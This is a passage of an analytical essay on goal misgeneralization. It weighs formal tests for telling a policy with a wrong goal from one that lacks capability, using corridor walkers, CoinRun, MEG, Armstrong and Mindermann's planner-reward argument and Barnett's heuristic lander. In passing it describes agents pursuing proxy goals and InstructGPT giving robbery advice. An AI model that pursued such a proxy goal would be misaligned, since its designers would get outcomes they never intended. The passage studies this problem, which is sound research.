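For the agent mixture, each of the 21 cells is equally likely to be the goal. A step towards the goal is correct, and any step that these walkers take on or past the goal cell is an error. With probability ε an agent moves at random, which is the error rule that Langosco and colleagues use for devices. In a corridor, a random move is still correct half the time. If a goal or rule gets w of the 20 moves wrong, the probability of the walk, averaged over ε, is

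L(w) = ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)^(20−w) · (ε/2)^w dε

This is about 0.095 for no errors, 0.0048 for one error and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ for ten. For walker A, a goal at cell 11 gives no errors, goals at cells 10 and 12 give one each, and so on outwards. The average over all 21 goals is 0.00505. For walker B, a goal at cell 21 gives no errors, a goal at cell 20 gives one, and so on, and the average is 0.00479.

Suppose first that a device sees only whether the cell ahead is open or a wall, and always makes the same move in response to each. There are then four possible devices. Neither walker ever faces a wall. A moved ten times in each direction with an open cell ahead, so every device gets ten of its moves wrong, and the agent description of A is favored by about 20,000 to 1. The two devices that go right when the cell ahead is open get all of B's moves right. The mixture of all four devices gives B's moves a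 probability of about 0.048, so the device description of B is favored by about 10 to 1.

Suppose the devices' input also includes their last move, as in the experiments of Orseau and colleagues. There are then 16 possible devices, and a quarter of them keep moving in the same direction whenever the way is open. These devices match A's behavior perfectly, so the odds now favor describing A as a device by nearly 5 to 1.

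Finally, if a device fixes a separate move for each cell, there are about two million devices. Each walker made its 20 moves from 20 different cells, so the average probability of its moves over all devices is (1/2)²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the test classifies both walkers as agents.

| What a device may respond to | Number of devices | Walker A | Walker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell ahead | 4 | Agent, about 20,000 to 1 | Device, about 10 to 1 |
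| Cell ahead and last move | 16 | Device, nearly 5 to 1 | Device, about 10 to 1 |
| Its own position | 2²¹ | Agent, about 5,300 to 1 | Agent, about 5,000 to 1 |

The walkers behaved the same way in every row. Orseau and colleagues use an error rule in which a walker that slips always makes the other move. Applying that rule lowers the 20,000 to 1 ratio to about 9,800 to 1 but changes none of the conclusions.

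"Go right when the way is open" and "reach cell 21" both predict every move, so the odds of 10 to 1 against B having a goal come from the weights of the two descriptions. The first has half of the weight among the devices, while the second has a twenty-first of the weight among the goals. In a corridor of 201 cells, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that a walker that went right from one end to the other was a device. Repeating the same runs would not change the odds much, because both descriptions would still predict every move.

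A trained network that sees the whole level can respond to its position, which is a reason to use the last row. But giving all two million tables equal weight also seems wrong, because "always go right" then gets no more weight than a jumble of lefts and rights. If simple tables got more weight, B would probably be classified as a device again.

Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the gridworld, so nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent, their best-known example, satisfies their formal definition. A rule for CoinRun would have to mention jumping and enemies as well as moving right, so a goal is more likely to be the better description there than it is for B. Still, the corridor gives no reason to assume that a goal would describe the CoinRun agent better than a rule would.

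### What its authors say about the definition

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since multi-agent systems, for example, do not fit it naturally.

Langosco later went further in the comments on a forum post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, and called the definition flawed in many ways. One objection was that an agent's inner goal is a different sort of object from a reward function. The reward function covers only states of the training environment, whereas the agent may model the world beyond that environment and may care about things in it. He also called it "generally sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution. He added that he didn't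 know of a definition without flaws of a similar size.

These complaints matter most to people who want the definition to identify an internal goal. Another commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* drops that requirement and defends the term by saying that the behavioural goal misgeneralizes. On this view, the description "It is after the coin" fit the CoinRun agent well in training but no longer did once the coin had moved.

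The commenter compares this with an image classifier that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. Before anyone shows it a husky without snow, "it detects huskies" and "it detects snow" describe it equally well. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that this defence requires only that a description of the policy worked in training and failed afterwards, which can happen with a plain rule as easily as with an agent.

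Extending the reward function to a new situation is less of a problem in CoinRun, because the coin is still there and the designers know they want the agent to get it. It could be a serious problem where the designers don't know what the training reward implies for the new situation, and so can't even say that the reward is low.

### Measuring goal-directedness without devices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) keeps Dennett's idea but does not compare agents with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system optimizes a given utility function than by guessing at random.

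To calculate it, one needs to know what behaviour a utility function U predicts. Perfect optimization would be too strict, since a bungling agent may still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything further. For a single decision d in situation s, this policy chooses with probability

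π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

The number β measures how rational the policy is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimization. The measure uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n)) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, and n is the number of options in each.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best β is ln 2, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess between the two options. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69.

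The score doesn't change if we double the utilities or add a constant to all of them. It is zero if the system can't affect the utility. If we don't know what goal a system might have, we can choose a class of utility functions, such as all functions of its position, and take the highest score in the class.

Both walkers in the corridor get the maximum of 0.69 per move, A for a utility that rises as it nears cell 11 and B for one that rises as it nears cell 21. The competent rule-follower now counts as fully goal-directed, even if "go right" would be a simpler description, because the measure compares the goal only with chance. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a policy's competence is directed at an outcome, but it isn't evidence that the policy has a goal *rather than* a rule.

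Poor performance can also count as goal-directed. A policy that minimizes a utility function gets the same score as one that maximizes it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. The sphere-visiting agent that followed the wrong partner did far worse than random on the intended reward, so by this measure it would be goal-directed with respect to that reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can give the score a negative sign in such cases.

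*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the policy was made to choose at random more often. Enlarging the goal region from one square to four lowered the score for the true reward, even though the policy was optimal each time, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if those squares in particular were its goal.

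The first result means that MEG, like the agent mixture, confuses competence with having a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of behavioural measures in general, since an agent that consistently fails may lack the capability rather than the goal. The paper proposes combining behaviour with evidence about the agent's internal representations.

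MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so we would learn little from finding that a language model is goal-directed towards the text it writes. But if a policy aims at something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and a lack of such evidence does not prove that the policy has no goal.

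Another result limits what one can learn from training behaviour. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week is also goal-directed towards its state tomorrow. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent had to reach the end of the level to get the coin, so an agent seeking the coin would also have looked as if it were seeking the end of the level.

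Distribution shift is a separate difficulty, because MEG describes only how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations where MEG was measured. Two almost identical policies may get very different scores if one different early move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might predict behaviour across shifts while spurious ones do so only on a particular distribution, but they leave this to future work.

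A researcher could classify a failure by computing the policy's score after the shift for both the intended goal and the suspected proxy. A high score for the proxy and a low one for the intended goal would suggest goal misgeneralization. Low scores for every utility function in a rich class would suggest that the policy has lost its competence. Computing these scores requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy for a video game but often impossible for a deployed system. The calculation may also be intractable in larger environments.

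### Is there anything to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

Some of their examples are aimed at the definition of MEG and seem to fail as objections. They argue that the definition is too permissive unless it is qualified, because in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that MEG is zero in this case, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but the degree they share is zero, which is the right answer.

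Another example is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on whether we treat its choices as leading to different states. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses uniformly at random, so MEG is zero either way.

Their objection about granularity is better. The mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or later, or whether it would go for the cheese in a different grid. Any goal stated as a list of conditions can be made finer by adding another condition, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions. More data would rule out some of these goals, but there will always be finer ones that nobody has tested. For walker B, nobody can distinguish "reach cell 21" from "get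 as far right as possible" without making the corridor longer. This doesn't show that B lacks a goal, but a high score for one goal leaves open which goal to attribute to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the simple causal model no longer applies. One can use game theory instead, but the calculations grow exponentially, and one must assume in advance how the mice reason about each other. Langosco and colleagues conceded the same gap for multi-agent systems.

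Looking for the goal inside the system has its own problems, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. Different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed towards cheese without representing cheese.

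Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for reliable statistics, the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. The networks only sorted points into two groups, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. The classifier was also given raw weights, while researchers who look for goals in networks often examine the activity that the weights produce. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the classifier may be at fault, though they tried both a linear and a non-linear one.

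They have more sympathy for attempts to separate capability from willingness. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates in controlled settings what an agent can do, calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares this with what the agent does. The method could tell a weak agent that tries hard from a strong agent that doesn't try. Shah and colleagues make much the same separation by requiring that the capability survive, but the comparison of agents with devices includes nothing equivalent.

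Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing what systems do in realistic simulations, without assuming that they have intentions, instead of measuring goals. They accept continued use of the measures as practical tools, provided that users state the assumptions and keep to settings where these are appropriate.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that attributing a goal is only an interpretation by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. The choice of candidates is still not objective, but other people can check it. In the corridor, a judge who reports only that walker B is a device leaves out what produced the verdict. If the judge also lists the four rules and the 21 goals, a reader who thinks a network can respond to its position can redo the calculation and get the opposite answer.

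## Choosing which goal to attribute, and telling a wrong goal from a mistake

A judge who finds that a policy is still competent after the shift has to say which goal to attribute to it. Shah and colleagues require very little of such a goal, since they count any task the policy already performs well as a goal consistent with its behaviour.

A model can have many goals in this sense. Suppose the flight-booking assistant gives weights c, s and n to cost, stops and night flights. It reproduces both of Alice's past choices as long as s is no larger than any of 3c, n − c and n + c. Whatever the other two weights are, a strong enough dislike of stops meets this condition. The goals that fit also change from one setting to the next.

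### Classifiers and a question about 6

The definition covers systems that few people would call agents. Shah and colleagues apply it to several image classifiers from earlier research:

- A program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Its goal might be to detect rulers.
- A program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to find it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Its goal might be to detect the hospital.
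- Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, but deliberately used only pictures of wolves with snow in them. It answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there wasn't. Its goal might be to detect snow.

This lets the distinction apply to programs that aren't agents, since none of these programs plans anything or affects what it sees next. But saying that a program's goal is to detect snow means only that its answer depends on snow. Machine-learning researchers already call this spurious correlation, and Shah and colleagues say that one can view that problem as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They think capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in classifiers, and easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward.

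The capability condition is hard to apply to the classifiers too. Shah and colleagues list the same capability for all of them, "image feature detection", which is too general to be much help. A network may detect snow very well and still be unable to recognize wolves. If training it on a few pictures of wolves on grass doesn't fix this, its failure is one of capability by their definition.

Shah and colleagues rely more on the word "goal" in their language-model example. They asked Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained ten examples, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to get from a user. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah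 and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

The results count against some rivals to this description. "Ask two questions" fits all ten examples in the prompt, but not Gopher's correct behaviour with one or three unknowns. If Gopher had the intended goal and mistook the number 6 for the name of a variable, it should also have asked about the 2, but it didn't. "Ask at least once" correctly predicts exactly one question. So attributing a goal can yield predictions that attributing a mistake doesn't, even for a system that may not want anything. However, a rule such as "the first reply is always a question" would predict the same behaviour.

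### The safeguard against trivial goals

Shah and colleagues rule out silly goals by requiring a near-optimal score on a non-trivial task. Requiring a near-optimal score is useful because it helps separate the wolf classifier, which is a very good snow detector, from the lesion program, which was only more likely to label an image "malignant" when it contained a ruler. That tendency doesn't make the lesion program a near-optimal ruler detector, so anyone applying the requirement should hesitate to attribute that goal to it.

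It is harder to apply when a policy pursues two things at once. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields, which destroy monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always around for the first 25 steps, so it makes sense to go for shields. Later the monsters are often all gone, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It didn't ignore apples, and they place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", summarizing it as "collect apples and shields". To score the agent on that goal, a judge has to decide how many apples a shield is worth, and a judge who picks the number after watching the agent can make almost any mixture look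 near-optimal.

It is also unclear how badly the agent must do on the intended goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues don't formally specify a reference value either. A judge has to choose both thresholds, preferably before running the test.

"Non-trivial" is the weakest part of the safeguard. The forum post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* excludes goals such as "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but its author admits having no theory of where to draw the line. The post suggests looking at what a goal predicts in new circumstances. Suppose two programs play perfect noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a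 giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly while the one using the table loses to almost anyone, so only the searching program looks as if it is trying to win.

The table passes the safeguard as a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, because its moves under the new rules are still excellent for getting three in a row, which is not a trivial task. The capability condition excludes it, since someone would have to rewrite most of the table to make it play the new game. A judge therefore needs both the safeguard and the capability condition.

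### Two goals in one CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues note that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and that identifying one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. Someone who wants to predict or repair an agent needs to know more. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues did test two rival objectives, "move right" and "move to the wall".

Their agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. For the test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. But the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it had passed through. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher near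 the end than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor has the goal of moving right and the critic has the goal of reaching the wall. The actor's goal is the relevant one if we want to know what the agent's behaviour serves, since only the actor picks the moves. The critic only forecasts reward. Its forecast of a reward next to the wall was correct in training, because the coin was there. When the coin is elsewhere, the forecast is false, and we would ordinarily call a false forecast a mistake. So the same experiment may contain a wrong goal in the actor and merely an error in the critic. The error would matter if training continued, because the critic's forecasts would then be used to train the actor.

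The permeable wall does not fully settle what the actor is after. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that wanted to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent could have done so. It had only encountered solid walls, and an agent that wants to press against a wall will pass through one that gives way. One could test the assumption by starting the agent on the far side and checking whether it can get back after a little tuning. Without such a check, it remains possible, if a bit strained, that the agent wants to be at the wall but can't handle a permeable one.

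### Yellow gems and red lines

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem).

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines. If it is meant to collect yellow things, it generalized well and made some errors. The training reward and the behaviour are the same under both intentions, so someone who doesn't know the intended goal can't classify this case, however much they know about the agent.

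The other 11% could also be either mistakes by an agent that is after yellow things or signs of a weaker attraction to lines. Varying the distances would help to tell these apart. If the agent mostly chooses the line when the line is much closer, attraction looks like the better explanation. "Yellow" is also only one description of what attracts the agent. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so "go to whatever contains green" fits too, and one would need to offer the agent a green gem to test that description.

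What training rewarded can be equally uncertain. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as a possible case of goal misgeneralization but leave the question open. OpenAI had fine-tuned this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. If so, the model did what its training rewarded and did not misgeneralize.

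### Hoarding keys

In the Keys and Chests maze, each chest takes one key to open, and the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

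The game shows the keys that the agent has collected as icons in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, even though there were still chests to open.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This is a fair description of the hoarding, but the agent may still be after chests and overestimate how many keys it will need because it has always been short of them.

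The icons are harder to classify. Chasing them is a mistake if the agent is after keys, but not if it is after anything that looks like a key. Oddly, requiring a near-optimal score favours the second, stranger goal. The agent collects no keys while it chases icons, so it scores very badly on that goal, but it may score very well on staying near pictures of keys.

We usually tell an aim from a mistake by watching what happens when the mistake is revealed. Someone who reaches for a painted apple stops after touching the canvas. But this agent's network sees only the current frame and has no memory, so it retains nothing from a failed attempt to grab an icon. "It wants the icons" and "it takes them for keys" may therefore never lead to different predictions. The hoarding is probably best classed as goal misgeneralization, and the icon-chasing as an additional failure of capability, because it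 keeps the agent from keys it would otherwise collect. This classification depends on a view about what is worth calling a goal.

An agent that is still learning can also look as if it has the wrong goal. In another gridworld from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As it learned to chop well, it usually felled every tree, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues treat the agent, at its most destructive, as having the goal of chopping as fast as possible. One could equally say that it was trying to get as much reward as it could and hadn't yet learned how. The time it took to learn restraint seems to favour this reading, but the agent also had very little to learn from with hardly any trees left.

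### Planner and reward

These disputes all have the same form, and a general result applies to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to infer a person's values from their actions. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. In these terms, a capability failure comes from the planner, and goal misgeneralization comes from the reward.

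For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as the planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. An observer can therefore assign any goal to anyone and attribute any behaviour that doesn't serve that goal to the planner. Several rewards may also fit the same good behaviour, but that is a different problem, which one can deal with by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even this observer cannot determine the planner.

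In their poker example, Alice can only call or fold. She holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of tens, so the cards suggest she will win. But Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests she will lose. Alice may want money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win.

| | She goes by the cards and expects to win | She goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
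|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect him to because he seems confident. Suppose that Bob then turns over the two tens and wins. If Alice wanted money, she misjudged her chances, but if she wanted Bob to win, she got what she wanted. We can't tell from her call alone whether anything went wrong.

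The same thing happens with a hypothetical CoinRun agent that chooses between left and right at two forks, one in training and one after the shift. In training, the coin and the end of the level are both on the right. After the shift, the coin is on the left and the end is still on the right. The agent goes right both times. The table shows what different planners would do with three rewards, listing the training move first.

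| Planner | Reach the coin | Reach the end | Avoid the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better move both times | right, left | **right, right** | left, left |
| Picks the worse move both times | left, right | left, left | **right, right** |
| Picks the better move in training and the worse one afterwards | **right, right** | right, left | left, right |
| Goes right whatever the reward | **right, right** | **right, right** | **right, right** |

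Six of the twelve pairs fit the behaviour, two for each reward. Pairing "reach the end" with a good planner gives the usual verdict of goal misgeneralization, while pairing "reach the coin" with a planner that breaks down after the shift makes the same behaviour a capability failure.

A judge needs a further assumption to choose between them. We might assume that the agent acted well by its own goal in training. This rules out "avoid the end" but leaves two pairs for each of the other goals. If we also assume that it acts well by its own goal after the shift, only "reach the end" is left. But then we have assumed that the planner didn't fail, which is what we wanted to find out. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour after a shift makes this second assumption. The verdict is circular unless the assumption can be supported, and the capability test is the natural place to look for that support.

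### Does simplicity help?

One would normally expect the simplest explanation to win. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. If one pair fits, so does its mirror image, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner minimizes instead of maximizing. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code. They also construct some degenerate pairs that are barely longer than the policy itself. One has a planner that follows the policy regardless and a reward of zero everywhere. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. (At the two forks, that is the same as a reward for reaching the end.)

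Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to specify exactly how each human bias works. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine.

A good objection to the conjecture is that a reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy. One could also make the same argument against physics, by replacing any theory with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list everything that ever happens, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. The objection seems even stronger for an agent in a maze than for humans, since "take the shortest path to the yellow thing" is much shorter than a table of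 all the agent's moves.

But this rules out only the degenerate pairs. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, and simplicity also does little to settle the disputes that come up in practice. "It is after the end of the level" is only one clause shorter than "it is after the coin, and expects the coin at the end of the level", which is little reason to prefer it.

### The right goal with the wrong beliefs

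An agent can make a mistake even when it chooses perfectly in light of its beliefs, because those beliefs may be false. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine this possibility under assumptions that strongly favour the observer. They assume that the observer knows what the agent wants, that the agent always does what its model of the world implies is best, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in training. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do after a shift.

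Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients have a good outcome with treatment 1, and half of them do with treatment 0. The AI is then used on patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The training data don't show how the other 60% would do with good blood pressure. All of them might do well, or none, so the AI may expect a good outcome in anything from 40% to 100% of cases with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0.

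These ranges overlap, so either choice is possible. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that match the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time after the shift and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time. An AI with the wrong model will pick the worse treatment even if it has the right goal.

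An observer can rule out a choice in this example only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. This is easier the more common the new situation was in training. If 90% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, each range would have been only 10 percentage points wide. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so training behaviour alone can't show what the agent expects from a coin elsewhere. An agent that wanted the reward and believed it comes from reaching the end would run past the coin too.

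We can work out what an animal believes by watching what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations. For language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and the paper calls the attribution "very underdetermined".

Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour usually separate goals from mistakes by assuming that mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind then bias the inference. If an agent always looks for the coin in the wrong place, such a method will tend to attribute to the agent the goal of being in that place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes such assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on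 language models.

### Getting a verdict

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says people tend to misread the result as either irrelevant or a reason to doubt everything. He takes it to show that an observer needs some assumptions that observation can't supply, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "this particular habit is a bias". He calls these normative assumptions. If we are lucky, a few labelled examples will be enough to teach an algorithm to tell preferences from biases. In his pessimistic scenario, the two are so entangled in the brain that each label helps only with very similar cases.

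Someone who has to classify a failed policy can often manage with modest assumptions:

- The policy has the same goal from one level to the next.
- The goal is something that went together with reward in training.
- The policy chooses about as well after the shift as before it, unless a capability test shows otherwise.

With these in place, a policy's behavior on new levels can count as evidence for or against a goal. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scores policies on levels where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal. It also scores them on levels where the two agree, to check that the low scores on the conflicting levels did not come from incompetence.

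A policy that achieves only the proxy when the goals conflict may still have the right goal and always make the same mistake. To test this, the judge has to find a situation that would reveal the mistake. In CoinRun, one could let the agent reach the end of a level with no coin there and the coin in plain view behind it. An agent that wants the coin and merely expected it at the end should turn back, while one that wants to be at the end, or to keep moving right, has no reason to.

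More generally, a judge can tell a wrong goal from a mistake by offering help. Help should remove a mistake, whereas a policy with a wrong goal will ignore the help or use it to pursue that goal more effectively. Once Alice has seen Bob's cards and knows that she will win, she should call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. But the policy has to be able to use the help. A language model can read a note saying that 6 is a number, but an agent that has never seen an arrow won't understand one pointing to the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann would add, correctly, that even the test with Alice assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Most judges will share that assumption, though, and they can state it along with the verdict.

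A commenter on Armstrong suggests getting further evidence by comparing what people do with what they approve of, since biases often affect the two differently while the underlying preferences stay the same. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic are a rough equivalent. They differ in how they respond to the wall, but neither responds to the coin. If the agent wanted the coin and was just bad at getting it, we would expect the critic's estimate to rise when a coin is in view, but it doesn't.

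## Policies made of heuristics: do the two failures become one?

Knowing how a policy behaves in every situation doesn't settle whether its failures come from its planner or its reward. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI safety, described a policy with only three rules, and reading them doesn't settle the question either.

Barnett took Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad, and made one change. During training, the pad is always red. What really makes a patch of ground a pad is that it lies between two flags, but the policy learns to respond to the colour instead:

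| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The policy checks where the red ground is, sets the thrusters, and repeats. It never compares possible actions or predicts where they will lead. If the pad is blue after training and a crater is red, the lander guides itself skilfully into the crater. (The lander in the discussion of quick tuning was a simpler version of this one.)

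Barnett first calls the lander "mistaken", like a person who confidently believes a falsehood and acts on it. He then partly retracts this, because the lander was right about where the red ground was. He thinks we can equally well describe it as having goals counter to ours. A commenter suspected that both descriptions attribute dispositions to the lander that it doesn't have, but had no better description.

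The choice affects how we classify the failure. If the lander's goal is to land on the pad and it is mistaken about where the pad is, it lacks an ability the task requires, telling a pad from a crater. If its goal is to land on red ground, it has every ability it needs but the wrong goal.

### The collapse argument

Barnett's remark suggests a more general argument, on which the two kinds of failure collapse into one when a policy consists of heuristics:

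1. A heuristic joins a cue to a response. No separate part of the policy represents an aim.
2. After the shift, the cue turns up without the thing it stood for in training.
3. "It wants the pad and takes the crater for one" and "it wants red ground" predict the same actions.
4. So nothing in the policy decides whether the failure is one of capability or of goal.

If this is right, a judge who can't classify the lander's failure has nothing more to find out. But people have disputed even the claim that the lander has no aim.

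### Does a set of rules contain an aim?

Hubinger, whose 2019 paper with colleagues introduced mesa-optimizers, replied that Barnett was describing ordinary optimization with an objective that depends on a switch statement, code that picks a response according to the case. Hubinger saw no reason to expect objectives to be smooth, so an agent might well have one made of separate pieces. He thought researchers could still find it with tools for examining networks, because a fixed list of cases is easy to understand. He worried more about agents whose objective changes as a result of their own optimization, as seems to happen in humans.

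Barnett answered with the example of a person who receives the instruction "If the coin lands heads, become a doctor, and if it lands tails, become a lawyer." It is more natural to say that this person is following a rule than that they are maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. Barnett thinks that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the source code does. One could similarly say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display. Hubinger and colleagues had made a very similar point about the bottle cap.

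The lander's supposed objective is better than the calculator's, though. "Get down safely on the red ground" is shorter than the three rules, and it could turn out to be false. One could test it on a moon with stronger gravity, where a craft trying to get down safely would burn its thrusters harder. This one keeps both at 35% and crashes. One could still say that it wants to land safely and doesn't know how, but that predicts nothing the rules don't. So Barnett seems to be right about the lander. Its rules serve an aim under ordinary conditions, but it has no aim that could adjust them when conditions change.

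Hubinger also thought, though he was uncertain, that an agent needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous. Barnett replied by imagining an agent with the same outer loop as the lander but a vast array of subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A commenter pointed out that finding the fastest route already involves search, and that humans might not have evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics worked equally well. Barnett accepted that the subroutines may search, but argued that the fault lies in the outer loop, which calls the wrong subroutine and does not search. In a newsletter summary of Barnett's post, Shah generally agreed that powerful agents could follow heuristics rather than search, and noted that people with other intuitions did not find the post convincing.

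Ants are a borderline case from the same discussion. A single ant may not search for anything internally, but the colony's trails together amount to a search for food. Ants can end up following one another in a circle, sometimes until they die. Each ant is still following competently, but the colony's search has failed, so a judge has to decide whether to test the ant or the colony.

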